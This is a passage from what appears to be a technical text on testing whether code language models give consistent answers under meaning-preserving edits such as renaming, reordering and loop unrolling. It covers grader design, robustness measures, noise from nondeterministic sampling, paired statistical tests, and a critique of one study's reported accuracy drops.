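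They had more trouble with programs that crash. At first they accepted an answer only if it contained the error's type or exact message. When they read the responses, they found correct predictions that were worded differently, so they added keywords, such as "infinite" for a program that never finishes. But a keyword can also match a wrong answer, such as "the loop is not infinite".

A softer text comparison such as BLEU, a translation score that measures how many short word sequences two texts share, doesn't solve the problem. *FVEval* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) had eight models write hardware assertions from English descriptions and used a commercial verification tool to prove whether each was equivalent to an expert's. BLEU was almost unrelated to equivalence, with correlation coefficients of 0.06 and 0.09 (1 would be a perfect correlation). Llama-3.1-8B had the highest BLEU score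 on the human-written test set, 0.525, but only 20% of its assertions were equivalent to the expert's. GPT-4o had a lower score, 0.503, but 46% of its assertions were equivalent. This is unsurprising, because `a && b` and `a || b` differ by one operator but mean different things, while `a && b` and `!(!a || !b)` look different but mean the same.

Kang and colleagues also give partial credit when one assertion implies the other, which raises GPT-4o's score to 58%. Partial credit is useful for measuring how close a model came, but a test of consistency should require full equivalence, because a weaker assertion for the mutant may miss a bug that the assertion for the original would have caught.

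A grader that depends on names can cause most of a measured effect. Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ALIAS* using TLA+, a language engineers use to specify how a system may behave over time. The machine-learning model reads an English description and writes a specification, and a program called a model checker explores every state the specified system can reach. The benchmark they studied gives the model checker the names of the properties to check, but the English description often omits those names.

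One of their tasks describes a barrier, a point where each process waits until all the others arrive. The model checker looks for a property called `TypeOK`, which the description doesn't mention. A model can guess this name because TLA+ authors use it by convention. After renaming, the model checker looks for `Octvcq`, which no model could guess. All five of Claude Opus 4.8's answers to the renamed task described the barrier correctly but failed for this reason.

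Bisharat and colleagues therefore built a second grader that ignores names. It tries up to 60 ways of pairing the variables in the model's specification with those in the reference, and uses the model checker to test whether the reference permits everything the model's specification permits, and vice versa. Without the reverse check, a specification of a system that never does anything would pass.

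On the 90 tasks that both graders could handle, renaming lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score by 10.4 points with the name-based grader and 3.1 points with the behavior-based one. For GPT-5, the drops were 2.4 and 0.0 points. The name-based grader was also too lenient in places, because it accepted a specification that defined `TypeOK` as simply "true".

Before using the new grader, they tested it on pairs of specifications that they already knew were equivalent or different. It accepted all 90 renamed copies of the reference specifications and all 56 copies with renamed operators, and rejected all 105 copies whose behavior they had deliberately changed. Any tester can check a grader this way, and can reuse the meaning-preserving copies made for testing the model to check that the grader accepts equivalent specifications.

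### The hardware-assertion study

The study by Aditi is a good example of the whole procedure, because its grader compares logic instead of text and its results show why one number isn't enough. The task is to read a fragment of a hardware design and write an assertion for each assignment in it. Here is a fragment with two assignments:

```
if (stop)
    speed = low;
else if (go)
    speed = high;
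```

The first assertion must require `speed == low` whenever `stop` is true. The second must require `speed == high` whenever `!stop && go` is true. A model that gives the second condition as just `go` is wrong, because the circuit sets `speed` to `low` when both signals are true.

The fragments come from VERT, a public dataset of 20,000 hardware fragments with reference assertions. Aditi kept the 10,400 that consist of nested `if` statements or chains of `if` and `else`, and removed 1,243 whose reference assertions didn't match the assignments one to one. From the rest, Aditi chose 40 programs with different structures, ten nested and ten chained with a clock signal, and ten of each without one. The 40 programs contain 295 assignments, which the study calls "behaviors" and scores separately.

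Two small open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, wrote the assertions. Both ran in compressed form on a computer with 16 GB of memory. The instructions were the same for every program, and the models always chose the most likely next token, so random sampling could not cause differences. Each model received the original programs and mutants with reordered operands, neutral names or redundant parentheses, which turned conditions like `a && b` into `((a) && (b))`. Reordering applied to 38 of the programs, which contain 280 behaviors.

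The grader changed the neutral names back to the original ones, then checked that the assertion followed the required format and timing, described the right assignment, and had a condition logically equivalent to the reference. It tested equivalence by comparing truth tables, so `!(a != b)` counted as `a == b`.

### Four counts and four measures

Each behavior falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the model was right before and after the mutation. These are the counts for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite under renaming:

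| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 128 (R, right both times) | 31 (L, lost) | 159 |
| **Wrong before** | 60 (G, gained) | 76 (W, wrong both times) | 136 |
| **Total** | 188 | 107 | 295 (N) |

Four measures follow from them:

| Measure | Formula | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy change | (R + G)/N − (R + L)/N = (G − L)/N | 29/295 = +9.8 points |
| Conditional robustness | R/(R + L) | 128/159 = 80.5% |
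| Invariance failure | L/(R + L) | 31/159 = 19.5% |
| Flip rate | (L + G)/N | 91/295 = 30.8% |

Conditional robustness and invariance failure add up to 100%, so a report needs only one of them.

After renaming, accuracy rose from 53.9% to 63.7%, but the model failed on almost a fifth of the behaviors it had previously handled correctly. A tester who looked only at accuracy would miss these failures and conclude that renaming helped. The change in accuracy depends only on the difference between gains and losses, because R cancels out of the formula. A change of zero could mean that no results changed, or that 50 behaviors broke while 50 others started working.

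The two accuracies don't narrow down the number of losses much. With 159 behaviors right before the change and 188 right after, L could be anything from 0 to 107, and invariance failure anything from 0% to 67%, so the tester has to match the results item by item.

The gains are also partly a concern, because 44% of the 136 behaviors that the model first got wrong became right when only the names changed. Aditi suggests that neutral names may remove misleading hints in some programs and useful ones in others, but the study doesn't test this explanation.

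### Results for all six conditions

The ranges in parentheses are 95% intervals:

| Model and mutation | Accuracy before → after | Lost / gained | Accuracy change, points | Invariance failure, % | Flip rate, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reordering | 70.0% → 67.1% | 19 / 11 | −2.9 (−10.4 to +2.9) | 9.7 (2.6–19.3) | 10.7 (4.7–18.4) |
| Qwen, renaming | 69.8% → 68.8% | 21 / 18 | −1.0 (−7.3 to +5.2) | 10.2 (4.7–16.6) | 13.2 (8.3–18.5) |
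| Qwen, parentheses | 69.8% → 58.6% | 45 / 12 | −11.2 (−21.3 to −2.2) | 21.8 (10.5–34.1) | 19.3 (10.7–28.9) |
| DeepSeek, reordering | 53.2% → 58.2% | 24 / 38 | +5.0 (−5.2 to +15.6) | 16.1 (8.4–24.5) | 22.1 (14.9–30.3) |
| DeepSeek, renaming | 53.9% → 63.7% | 31 / 60 | +9.8 (−2.5 to +21.6) | 19.5 (8.8–30.6) | 30.8 (23.0–38.9) |
| DeepSeek, parentheses | 53.9% → 49.8% | 43 / 31 | −4.1 (−13.7 to +6.1) | 27.0 (17.1–36.9) | 25.1 (17.7–32.8) |

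Both models lost correct behaviors under every mutation. Redundant parentheses caused the largest losses, although they leave the names and order of the operands unchanged and, if anything, make the grouping clearer.

The intervals are wide because the study has only 40 programs. Behaviors from the same program aren't independent, since the model produces them in one response and one misreading can spoil several. Aditi therefore drew 40 programs at random from the 40, allowing repeats (38 from 38 for reordering), recalculated each measure, and did this 10,000 times. Each interval contains the middle 95% of the results.

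Of the six accuracy changes, only Qwen's 11.2-point drop with redundant parentheses has an interval that excludes zero. DeepSeek's 9.8-point gain under renaming could therefore be due to which programs were sampled. All the intervals for invariance failure lie above zero, but this means less than it seems to because invariance failure can't be negative. Losses raise it even when gains offset them in the accuracy change. The lower ends of these intervals, which range from 2.6% to 17.1%, are more informative.

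Aditi also read 30 of the losses, five for each combination of model and mutation, to check that they weren't grading mistakes. All 15 of Qwen's were real errors. Thirteen of DeepSeek's 15 were errors in the condition. In the other two, it merged several assignments into one assertion, which broke the required format, so those two show a failure to follow instructions more than a logical error.

The errors in the conditions often involved parts of the program that the mutation hadn't touched. After reordering, for example, Qwen left out the requirement that an earlier branch be false, as in writing `go` instead of `!stop && go`. With extra parentheses, it turned "not (a or b)" into "not a or not b". When only `a` is true, the first is false and the second is true.

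Thirty correct verdicts are reassuring, but if the sample was random, up to about 10% of the losses could still be the grader's mistakes. Aditi read only losses, so the check doesn't cover the gains. A plain truth table also treats `n == 1` and `n == 2` as unrelated statements that could both be true, so it wrongly rejects `n == 2` as a replacement for `n != 1 && n == 2`, although the two always agree.

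The programs are short, partly synthetic and limited to `if` and `else`, and both models are small by the standards of late 2026. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often a leading model would fail on an industrial design. More generally, the study shows that accuracy can improve even when many correct answers become wrong.

In a follow-up, *EquivSVA* (2026), Aditi replaced the truth tables with formal verification tools and the small rewrites with larger differences in structure. The dataset contains 120 circuits, each in four equivalent versions. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote assertions for all four versions of 24 circuits, and the tools checked whether each assertion was true of its design. The number of true assertions differed between versions for 14 of the 24. Requiring equal counts is a looser output relation than equivalence, because two versions can have the same number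 of true assertions but different ones. An assertion can also be true but useless, such as "speed equals speed". The dataset therefore includes three faulty versions of each circuit, and a useful assertion should fail on at least one.

None of the model's 96 responses followed the requested format exactly, but 68 contained valid code once the grader extracted the assertions from the surrounding text. A grader that required the exact format would have scored every response as wrong, making the model look perfectly consistent.

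### Requiring every variant to be right

The four measures compare the original with one mutant. When each item has several mutants, the tester can average over them or count an item as correct only if the model is right on all of them. In *ReCode*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) introduced the second approach for models that write code. They make s random variants of each programming problem, run the model's solutions on unit tests, and call the model robust on a problem only if it solves all s variants.

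With one answer per variant, their main measure, Robust Pass, is the share of problems on which the model is robust. If the model gives n answers per variant, they group the first answers to all the variants, then the second answers, and so on, and count the number of groups, r, in which every answer is correct. The score for one problem is the chance that a random choice of k groups includes at least one of these:

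RPₛ@k = 1 − C(n − r, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The final score is the average over all problems. With ten groups of which four are fully correct, a problem scores 0.4 for k = 1 and 1 − 15/45, or about 0.67, for k = 2.

They add two measures that compare results on the variants with results on the original problems. Robust Drop is the relative fall from ordinary accuracy to Robust Pass. Robust Relative adds up the problems lost and gained. A problem is lost if the model solved the original but fails at least one variant, and gained if it failed the original but solves at least one variant.

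With a single variant and a single answer, Robust Relative becomes the flip rate, (L + G)/N, and Robust Drop becomes (L − G)/(R + L). Gains can therefore offset losses in Robust Drop, as they do in the accuracy change. For DeepSeek under renaming, Robust Drop would be −18%, which means accuracy improved.

The all-or-nothing rule can lower scores sharply. CodeGen-16B, a code model from 2022, solved 54.9% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard set of programming tasks, when the prompt included half of the solution. Wang and colleagues then made six kinds of change to that half, including operand swaps and renaming, with five variants of each. The model solved every variant for only 15.9% of the problems.

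Part of such a fall occurs simply because the model must solve every variant. If a model solves each variant with a probability of 95%, and the variants are independent, it solves all of 5 variants 77% of the time and all of 30 variants 21% of the time. The score is therefore meaningless without the number of variants. Wang and colleagues recommend five variants for each kind of change, because the computation grows in proportion to the number of variants while the score falls more and more slowly.

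In practice the variants aren't independent, and comparing the all-right score with the average shows how failures are distributed. Spiess and colleagues had models predict the output of 684 short programs for ten new inputs each. New inputs change the question, not just its wording, but the scoring is the same. GPT-5.2 got 99.1% of the original inputs right and 79.6% of the new ones. It got all ten new inputs right for 56.1% of the programs, compared with the roughly 10% expected if its errors had been spread at random (0.796 to the tenth power). The errors were therefore concentrated in certain programs. A developer would find this easier to deal with than errors that could turn up anywhere, provided the difficult programs can be recognized.

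### Scoring without reference answers

Without reference answers, the tester can't fill in the four counts but can still report the violation rate, which is the number of violations divided by the number of pairs tested. This rate differs slightly from the flip rate because it also counts pairs in which the model gives two different wrong answers.

When an item has only one right answer, each violation means at least one error, so a violation rate based on exact comparison sets a lower limit on errors. With more variants, the minimum number of errors is the number of answers outside the largest matching group. If a model predicts 7, 7, 7 and 3 for four versions of `total`, at least one answer is wrong, and if it predicts 7, 7, 3 and 3, at least two are.

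This lower bound can be far below the real number of errors. DeepSeek's 91 flips under renaming mean that at least 91 of its 590 answers were wrong, or 15%. In fact 243 were wrong, or 41%, mostly on behaviors it got wrong both times, which cause no flip.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, measured how much this kind of test misses. They ran about 560,000 tests on three language models, using tasks such as answering questions and judging the sentiment of a review, and compared the violations with known answers for the source cases:

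| | Source answer right | Source answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Relation holds** | about 53% | about 27% |
| **Violation** | about 11% | about 10% |

The tests flagged only about a quarter of the wrong source answers. But in roughly half of the violations, the source answer was right, so the mutant probably exposed an error that the labelled data alone would have missed.

For free text, the grader also has to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. Cho and colleagues used a language model to turn each answer into a list of numbers, and counted two answers as equivalent if the similarity between their lists was above 0.8. They read 967 of the reported violations and judged 62% to be real. Many false alarms came from mutations that had changed the meaning, but the similarity score caused others, for example by failing to match "unknown" with another way of saying that the answer isn't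 known. The comparison caused no false alarms when the model being tested had to choose one of three fixed labels. Terragni (2026) writes in *From Untestable to Testable* that the similarity score effectively becomes part of the oracle. He expects fewer false alarms for code, because a grader can compile and run it.

Similarity scores are a poor choice for mathematics even when a reference solution exists. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026) scores answers to 19 science problems by their similarity to a reference solution and calls a model stable on a problem if rewording changes the score by less than 0.05. Two long solutions that differ only in a minus sign could easily score within 0.05 of each other, though only one is right. A more stable model can also score lower. Qwen3-30B was stable in 79.6% of cases with an average score of 0.51, while Hermes-4-70B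 was stable in 50.7% with an average of 0.67.

### Choosing what to report

| What the tester wants to know | Measure to report |
|---|---|
| Would the model do better or worse on code written in another style? | accuracy change |
| Will a correct answer survive a harmless edit? | invariance failure |
| How much do results depend on the way the input is written? | flip rate |
| Is the model right on an item however it is written? | share of items right on every variant, with the number of variants |
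| Has a new model or prompt become less consistent, when there are no reference answers? | violation rate |

Any measure of consistency should be reported alongside accuracy, because a bug detector that always answers "no bug" has a flip rate and an invariance failure of zero. For a very weak model, invariance failure is also calculated from few items, so one lost answer out of ten counts as 10%.

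Comparing two models by invariance failure can be misleading because each model is scored only on the items it originally got right. In the hardware study, that was 206 behaviors for Qwen and 159 for DeepSeek under renaming. The stronger model's set may include harder items, where a meaning-preserving change could be more likely to cause an error. A fairer comparison uses only the items that both models got right in their original form.

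Published studies make such comparisons difficult. Asgari and colleagues found that the most common measure in their review, the F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms), appeared in only 12 of 45 studies. Papers also used several names for the attack success rate, which is usually an invariance failure measured after a search for the most damaging mutant. They rarely gave confidence intervals. Publishing the four counts for each mutation would let readers calculate accuracy change, invariance failure and flip rate. To calculate confidence intervals or the share of items right on every variant, readers would also need the result for each item.

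## Ruling out noise and counting errors

Even with valid mutants and a sound grader, a test can make a model look more fragile than it is. Many models generate text partly at random, so the same input may produce different answers on two runs. And if a mutation applies to only some of the programs, a tester who divides by the wrong total can make a small drop in accuracy look huge.

### Flips without a mutation

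A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a score, and a setting called the temperature, T, controls how strongly the choice favors high scores. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) gives the usual formula, in which a token with score yᵢ has the probability

e^(yᵢ/T) / Σ e^(yⱼ/T).

Suppose the model is choosing between "7", with a score of 2, and "8", with a score of 1. It picks "7" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, and more than 99.99% of the time at 0.1. But if the scores are 2 and 1.99, it picks "7" only about 52% of the time even at 0.1. So lowering the temperature this far barely reduces randomness when the scores are nearly equal.

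Now suppose that a model gets each item right with probability p, independently on each run. Two runs of the same input differ if the first is right and the second wrong, which has probability p(1 − p), or the reverse, which has the same probability. The expected flip rate is therefore 2p(1 − p). For p = 0.9 and 100 items, these are the expected counts:

| | Right on second run | Wrong on second run |
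|---|---|---|
| **Right on first run** | 81 | 9 |
| **Wrong on first run** | 9 | 1 |

With the input unchanged, the flip rate is 18% and the invariance failure rate is 10% (9 out of 90). The expected change in accuracy is zero because losses and gains are equally likely.

Real items differ in difficulty, which lowers the noise. A model with 90% accuracy might get the same 90 of 100 items right on every run, so nothing flips. Or it might always get 80 right and have a 50% chance on each of the other 20, which gives an expected flip rate of 10% and an invariance failure of 5.6%. For independent runs at 90% accuracy, the expected flip rate from noise alone can be anywhere from 0% to 18%, so the tester has to measure it.

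Noise has a larger effect when a model has to get every variant right, and larger still when the tester searches for a damaging mutant. If the model answers correctly with probability p = 0.9 on every run, a search through 50 harmless mutants would turn up at least one wrong answer 99.5% of the time by chance alone. The tester should therefore rerun the selected mutant before counting it as a failure.

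### Control runs

Running the original at least twice and calculating the same measures between those runs gives an estimate of the noise. If the invariance failure rate is 15% between original and mutant and 10% between two runs of the original, the mutation accounts for about 5 percentage points. A test with five mutants per item needs five runs of the original for comparison.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a "null test" that compares two samples from the same model. Any difference between them must come from noise or a fault in the procedure. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) only repeats unchanged multiple-choice questions, and it reports low consistency in the answers. Each answer was a single letter, so a grader misreading the wording is very unlikely to have caused the differences.

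Repeating the mutant as well gives a more sensitive test. Say the model gets an item right with probability p in its original form and q in its mutated form. Subtracting the average of the two control flip rates from the flip rate between original and mutant leaves

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)².

The result is zero if the mutation makes no difference to the item and positive if it changes the probability in either direction. Suppose a renaming lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.7 on half the items and raises it from 0.7 to 0.9 on the other half. Accuracy stays at 80%. The flip rate is 34% between original and mutant, and 30% in each control. The excess is 4 points, or 0.04, and its square root, 0.2, is the size of the change. A tester looking only at accuracy would miss the effect, and one looking only at the 34% flip rate would greatly overestimate it.

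Noise is a particular problem with AI agents, which make many decisions in a single run. Drăgoi (2026), in *Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?*, tested the coding agents Claude Code and Codex on 25 programming tasks from two Java projects. Each task also had three mutated versions, which successively added renaming, changes to control flow and a new order of methods. Renaming changed about 900 names per task on average. Neither agent showed the loss of accuracy that earlier studies had found in models working without tools, and Claude Code's success rate went up. But the variation between runs was often larger than the effect Drăgoi was looking for, so Drăgoi concludes only that the agents are "most likely robust".

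### Why temperature 0 doesn't remove all variation

The same input often gives different answers even at temperature 0, where the model always takes the token with the highest score. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* examined this on eight multiple-choice tasks, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites its finding that accuracy can vary by double-digit percentages between repeated runs.

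Part of the cause is rounding, which makes the result of 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 depend on how a computer groups the additions. A model's scores come from very long sums. Rounding doesn't explain the variation by itself, because a computer that groups the additions the same way every time gets the same result. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes the other part of the cause, which He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab identified. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change how it groups the additions. The scores for one request then depend slightly on how many other people are using the server.

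A tiny change in the scores matters only when two tokens are nearly tied. If it reverses their order, the model writes a different token, and everything after that may differ too. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much token probabilities varied across several kinds of processor and found that the variation was negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

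Testers who run a model on their own hardware can fix the batch size or use software whose results don't depend on it. At temperatures above 0, they can also fix the random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random choices. Testers who use a company's server usually can't do either, so they need control runs even at temperature 0.

Even when a setup is perfectly repeatable and the control runs agree completely, near-ties remain, and any edit could tip them, including an extra blank line. A flip after renaming may therefore not be specific to renaming. To find out whether renaming matters more than other edits, a tester should also test an edit that ought not to matter at all. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) advises against changing the temperature merely to reduce variance. If users will run the model at a temperature of 1, results at 0 don't measure the behavior they will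 get.

### Paired tests

When each original has a mutant, the tester should compare them item by item. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the items whose result changed. If the mutation makes no difference, each change is as likely to be a loss (L) as a gain (G), like a coin toss. The test statistic is

(L − G)² / (L + G),

and for independent items a value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than about 5% of the time. If there are only a few changes, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability directly. Seven losses and one gain look decisive, but eight tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven 7% of the time.

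Sampling noise is as likely to produce a loss as a gain, so it doesn't bias this test, although it does bias invariance failure. The statistic is zero for the 9 losses and 9 gains in the table above. But real losses and gains also cancel out, as they do in the accuracy change, so the test can't replace the comparison with control runs.

Pairing and repetition both make a test more precise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses HumanEval, which has 164 problems, as an example. For a model that solves half of them, the standard error (the typical size of the random error) is about 4 points. Comparing two such models on separate sets of problems would give a standard error of about 5.5 points. Comparing them problem by problem lowers it to about 4, and averaging over repeated answers lowers it to 1 or 2. Averaging removes only the noise in the answers and doesn't reduce the error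 that comes from the choice of problems.

A small test can't show that a model is robust, because it would miss anything but a large effect. With 25 independent tasks, one run of each version and a flip rate of 18%, the 95% interval for the accuracy change is about ±17 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift* uses equivalence tests, in which the researcher decides in advance the largest difference that counts as unimportant. If that limit is 3 points, the whole interval has to lie between −3 and +3. At the same flip rate, that would take almost 800 independent tasks even if the measured change were zero.

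Nine models, five mutations and two sets of programs make 90 comparisons. At the 5% level, four or five of these would look significant even if the mutations had no effect. The tester can require stronger evidence for each comparison or choose the few that matter before running the test.

### Resampling by program

McNemar's test assumes that the items are independent, but many of the behaviors in Aditi's hardware study came from the same program, so they weren't. For DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite under renaming, with 31 losses and 60 gains, the statistic is 29²/91, or 9.2. If the behaviors were independent, a value at least that large would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time, and the 95% interval for the accuracy change would be about +3.6 to +16.1 points. Aditi resampled whole programs instead and got an interval of −2.5 to +21.6 points, which includes zero.

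*evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluation results, warns that standard errors that allow for such grouping can be more than three times as large as the usual ones. In Aditi's example they are almost twice as large. The same applies when a program has several mutants. Ten mutants of each of 40 programs are not 400 independent tests, because a model that fails on one version of a program may well fail on the others. The tester should resample the programs, keeping all the mutants of each one together.

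Programs can also belong to larger groups, such as projects. Of Drăgoi's 25 tasks, 18 came from one project and 7 from another, and tasks from the same project share code and naming habits. Two projects are too few to resample, so it is impossible to calculate how well the result would generalize to a third.

### Programs that the mutation can't change

The applicability of a mutation affects the score even when there is no noise at all. Suppose a test has 100 programs, of which 30 contain a loop that the mutation can rewrite. The model solves 90 of the originals, including 27 of the 30 with a suitable loop. After the mutation it solves 21 of those 30. The tester could count this in several ways:

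| Method | Before | After | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only the 30 programs that changed | 27/30 = 90% | 21/30 = 70% | 20 points |
| Count the 70 missing mutants as failures | 90/100 = 90% | 21/100 = 21% | 69 points |
| Reuse the original results for the other 70 | 90/100 = 90% | 84/100 = 84% | 6 points |

Only the first row measures the effect of the mutation on the programs it changed. The second row greatly overstates this effect, and the third leaves out most of it.

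The "before" score must also come from the same 30 programs. If they are harder than average and the model solved only 24 of them (80%) in their original form, the real drop is 10 points, but comparing 70% with the overall 90% would make it look like 20. Aditi avoided this by recalculating the original accuracy for the 38 programs that reordering could change, so Qwen starts at 70.0% for reordering and at 69.8% for the other mutations.

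Counting missing mutants as failures produces a recognizable pattern in the results. If a mutation applies to a fraction *a* of the programs and has no effect on the model, the score after the mutation is *a* times the score before. The ratio of the two scores is therefore roughly *a* for every model, and the best models lose the most points because their scores were highest to begin with.

### A reported drop of 70 points

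This pattern appears in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (Orvalho and Kwiatkowska, 2025), in which models had to predict the output of Python programs. The programs were 479 solutions to programming-contest problems, from LiveCodeBench, and 800 short functions written by a language model, from CRUXEval.

They used five mutations. They replaced a name with a random string such as `eAJMfVcq`, mirrored comparisons (`n % 2 == 0` became `0 == n % 2`), exchanged the `if` and `else` branches while negating the condition, turned `for` loops into `while` loops, and partly unrolled loops. Unrolling takes the last one or two rounds out of a `while` loop and writes them after it. Here is a function that adds up the even numbers in a list, with its last round unrolled:

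```python
def add_even(nums):
    total, i = 0, 0
    while i < len(nums) - 1:       # originally: while i < len(nums)
        if nums[i] % 2 == 0:
            total += nums[i]
        else:
            total += 0
        i += 1
    if i < len(nums):              # the last round, now outside the loop
        if nums[i] % 2 == 0:
            total += nums[i]
        else:
            total += 0
    return total
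```

For the list `[2, 3]` it correctly returns 2. A tool that wrote `total += nums[i]` in the final branch would make it return 5, but a test on a list that ends in an even number would not reveal the mistake. Orvalho's lecture slides, *From Brittle LLM Code Reasoning to MaxSAT-Based Verified Repairs* (2026), include a similar example with the correct final branch. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska also checked that each mutant kept the original's meaning, which they defined as giving the right output for every example in the program's test suite.

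The first version of the paper tested six open models with up to 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and found accuracy changes between −8 and +3 points. The latest version covers nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, and reports drops of up to 70 points. It concludes that even the best commercial models are fragile. The largest drops come from loop unrolling. These are the LiveCodeBench scores that Orvalho's slides give for eight of the nine models:

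| Model | Original | After unrolling | Change, points | After ÷ original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 32.6% | 10.4% | −22.1 | 0.32 |
| CodeGemma | 33.2% | 10.9% | −22.3 | 0.33 |
| GraniteCode | 34.9% | 8.4% | −26.5 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.2 | 38.6% | 9.4% | −29.2 | 0.24 |
| SemCoder | 48.0% | 15.2% | −32.8 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 50.5% | 15.4% | −35.1 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 29.0% | −68.1 | 0.30 |
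| Gemini 3 | 100.0% | 29.6% | −70.4 | 0.30 |

The ninth model, Qwen2.5-Coder, falls in the same range. Gemini 3 solves three times as many of the original programs as Mistral, yet each keeps about 30% of its score. On CRUXEval the models also keep similar shares, from about 25% to 32%. Real fragility is very unlikely to affect such different models so evenly. The obvious explanation is that only about 30% of the LiveCodeBench programs contained a loop that the tool could unroll, and that the other 70% counted as failures. The paper's latest version describes its scores as percentages of distinct programs solved, which fits this explanation, but it doesn't give the number of programs that each mutation changed.

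The first version provides stronger evidence. SemCoder's original score is 48.0% in both versions, and the shares of programs that it solved only after a mutation are also identical for all five mutations. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska therefore seem to have used the same answers both times, but the scores on the mutants differ:

| SemCoder on LiveCodeBench | First version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
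| Original programs | 48% | 48.0% |
| `for` to `while` | 44% | 40.1% |
| Mirrored comparisons | 48% | 48.9% |
| Renaming | 49% | 62.4% |
| Exchanged branches | 42% | 40.3% |
| Loop unrolling | 48% | 15.2% |

If the first version divided by the number of mutants and the latest version divided by all 479 programs, both unrolling scores are correct, and unrolling had no visible effect on SemCoder. Unrolling may also have had almost no effect on Gemini 3, despite the 70-point drop in its score. Gemini 3 solved 29.6% of the programs after unrolling, and if only that share had a mutant, it solved every program it could have.

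### What the study does show

Renaming has the opposite problem. Each program could have up to two mutants, and a count of distinct programs treats a program as solved if the model solves either one. This would explain why SemCoder's renaming score rose from 49% to 62.4%. If every program had two renamed versions, these figures imply that SemCoder solved exactly one of them for about 27% of the programs. That would be a sign of real instability that isn't visible in the higher score.

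The published tables also allow a rough estimate of invariance failure under renaming. SemCoder solved 48.0% of the programs in their original form and another 23.6% only after renaming, so it solved 71.6% in at least one form. It solved 62.4% after renaming, so the other 9.2% were programs it solved originally but in no renamed version, or 19% of its original successes. The same calculation gives about 22% for Llama 3.2 and less than 1% for GPT-5.2. Programs without a renamed mutant can't account for much of this, since GPT-5.2 solved 98.5% of the programs after renaming, so at least that many had one.

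Gemini 3 is the exception, with a drop from 100% to 68.1% under renaming that applicability can't explain. The drop might reflect real fragility, but the experiments had a 90-second time limit, and a slow answer or a failed request would look the same in the table. Spiess and colleagues found much smaller drops for Gemini 3 Pro on similar tasks.

Repeated feedback also complicates the results. When a model gave a wrong answer, the testing software marked it wrong and prompted the model again, for up to five rounds, so a wrong first answer to a mutant could still end up counted as a success. On a yes-or-no question, this feedback reveals the correct answer. SemCoder and Mistral got only one attempt because they don't support conversations. At least 8.6% of GPT-5.2's correct answers to the original LiveCodeBench programs came after such feedback, so its first-attempt accuracy was at most about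 89%, well below the reported 97%.

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska also read the models' explanations for the original LiveCodeBench programs. They judged that 55% of Llama 3.2's correct answers rested on flawed reasoning, but only 0.2% of those from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. Some of these judgments look generous. One task was to count the whole-number points covered by the ranges 1 to 3 and 5 to 8. After a correction, Llama 3.2 gave the right answer, 7, but its explanation listed only six points, omitting the number 3. They classified this reasoning as sound.

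Finally, the study counts the programs that each model solved only in some mutated form. With all five mutations, these add 36.5 points to SemCoder's score and 26.9 to Llama 3.2's. But a model gets up to ten extra chances at each program, one per mutant, and according to the first version of the paper, most of the models ran at a temperature of 0.1, so their answers could vary between runs. Running each original program ten more times would have shown how much of the gain came from extra attempts. SemCoder ran at temperature 0 with a single attempt per program, so its gain is better evidence that the form of the program matters.

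### What to report

A reader can check for these errors only if the report gives the following:

- the number of programs each mutation changed, the number of mutants per program, and the original score on the same programs;
- the number of runs per item, and whether an item counts as solved after one success, most runs or all of them;
- the exact model version, temperature, time limit and number of attempts, with timeouts and failed requests counted separately from wrong answers;
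- the results of control runs on the unchanged input, and the unit used for resampling;
- how the tester checked that the mutants keep their meaning, and how many failed. Hort and colleagues had to reject 23 of 39 published transformations, so a citation to earlier work isn't enough.

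## Results when variables are renamed

Renaming variables lowers the accuracy of most models. The loss ranges from too small to measure in some tests to more than half of the correct answers in one. It depends largely on what the new names suggest and on whether the model has other clues to what a variable is for.

### Predicting the name of a method

Rabin and colleagues tested three neural networks that read the body of a Java method and predict its name. Two of them, code2vec and code2seq, read a method as a set of paths through its syntax tree. The third, GGNN, reads it as a graph with extra connections that show how data passes from one part of the method to another. The researchers trained each network on a small, a medium and a large collection of code. They then renamed one variable at a time to a neutral name such as `var0`, which gave them about 1.8 million mutants. In each cell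 below, the first figure is the share of all predictions that changed, and the second is the invariance failure calculated from their counts:

| Collection | code2vec | code2seq | GGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 54.9% / 34% | 57.2% / 31% | 28.2% / 4% |
| Medium | 46.6% / 27% | 48.8% / 29% | 36.0% / 5% |
| Large | 42.1% / 17% | 47.0% / 24% | 31.9% / 5% |

The first figure is high mainly because these networks were usually wrong to begin with. For code2vec on the large collection, 37.4 of the 42.1 points come from one wrong name replacing another. Its accuracy fell only from 18.7% on the original methods to 16.8% on their mutants. The invariance failure is more useful, and by that measure GGNN kept almost all of its correct answers.

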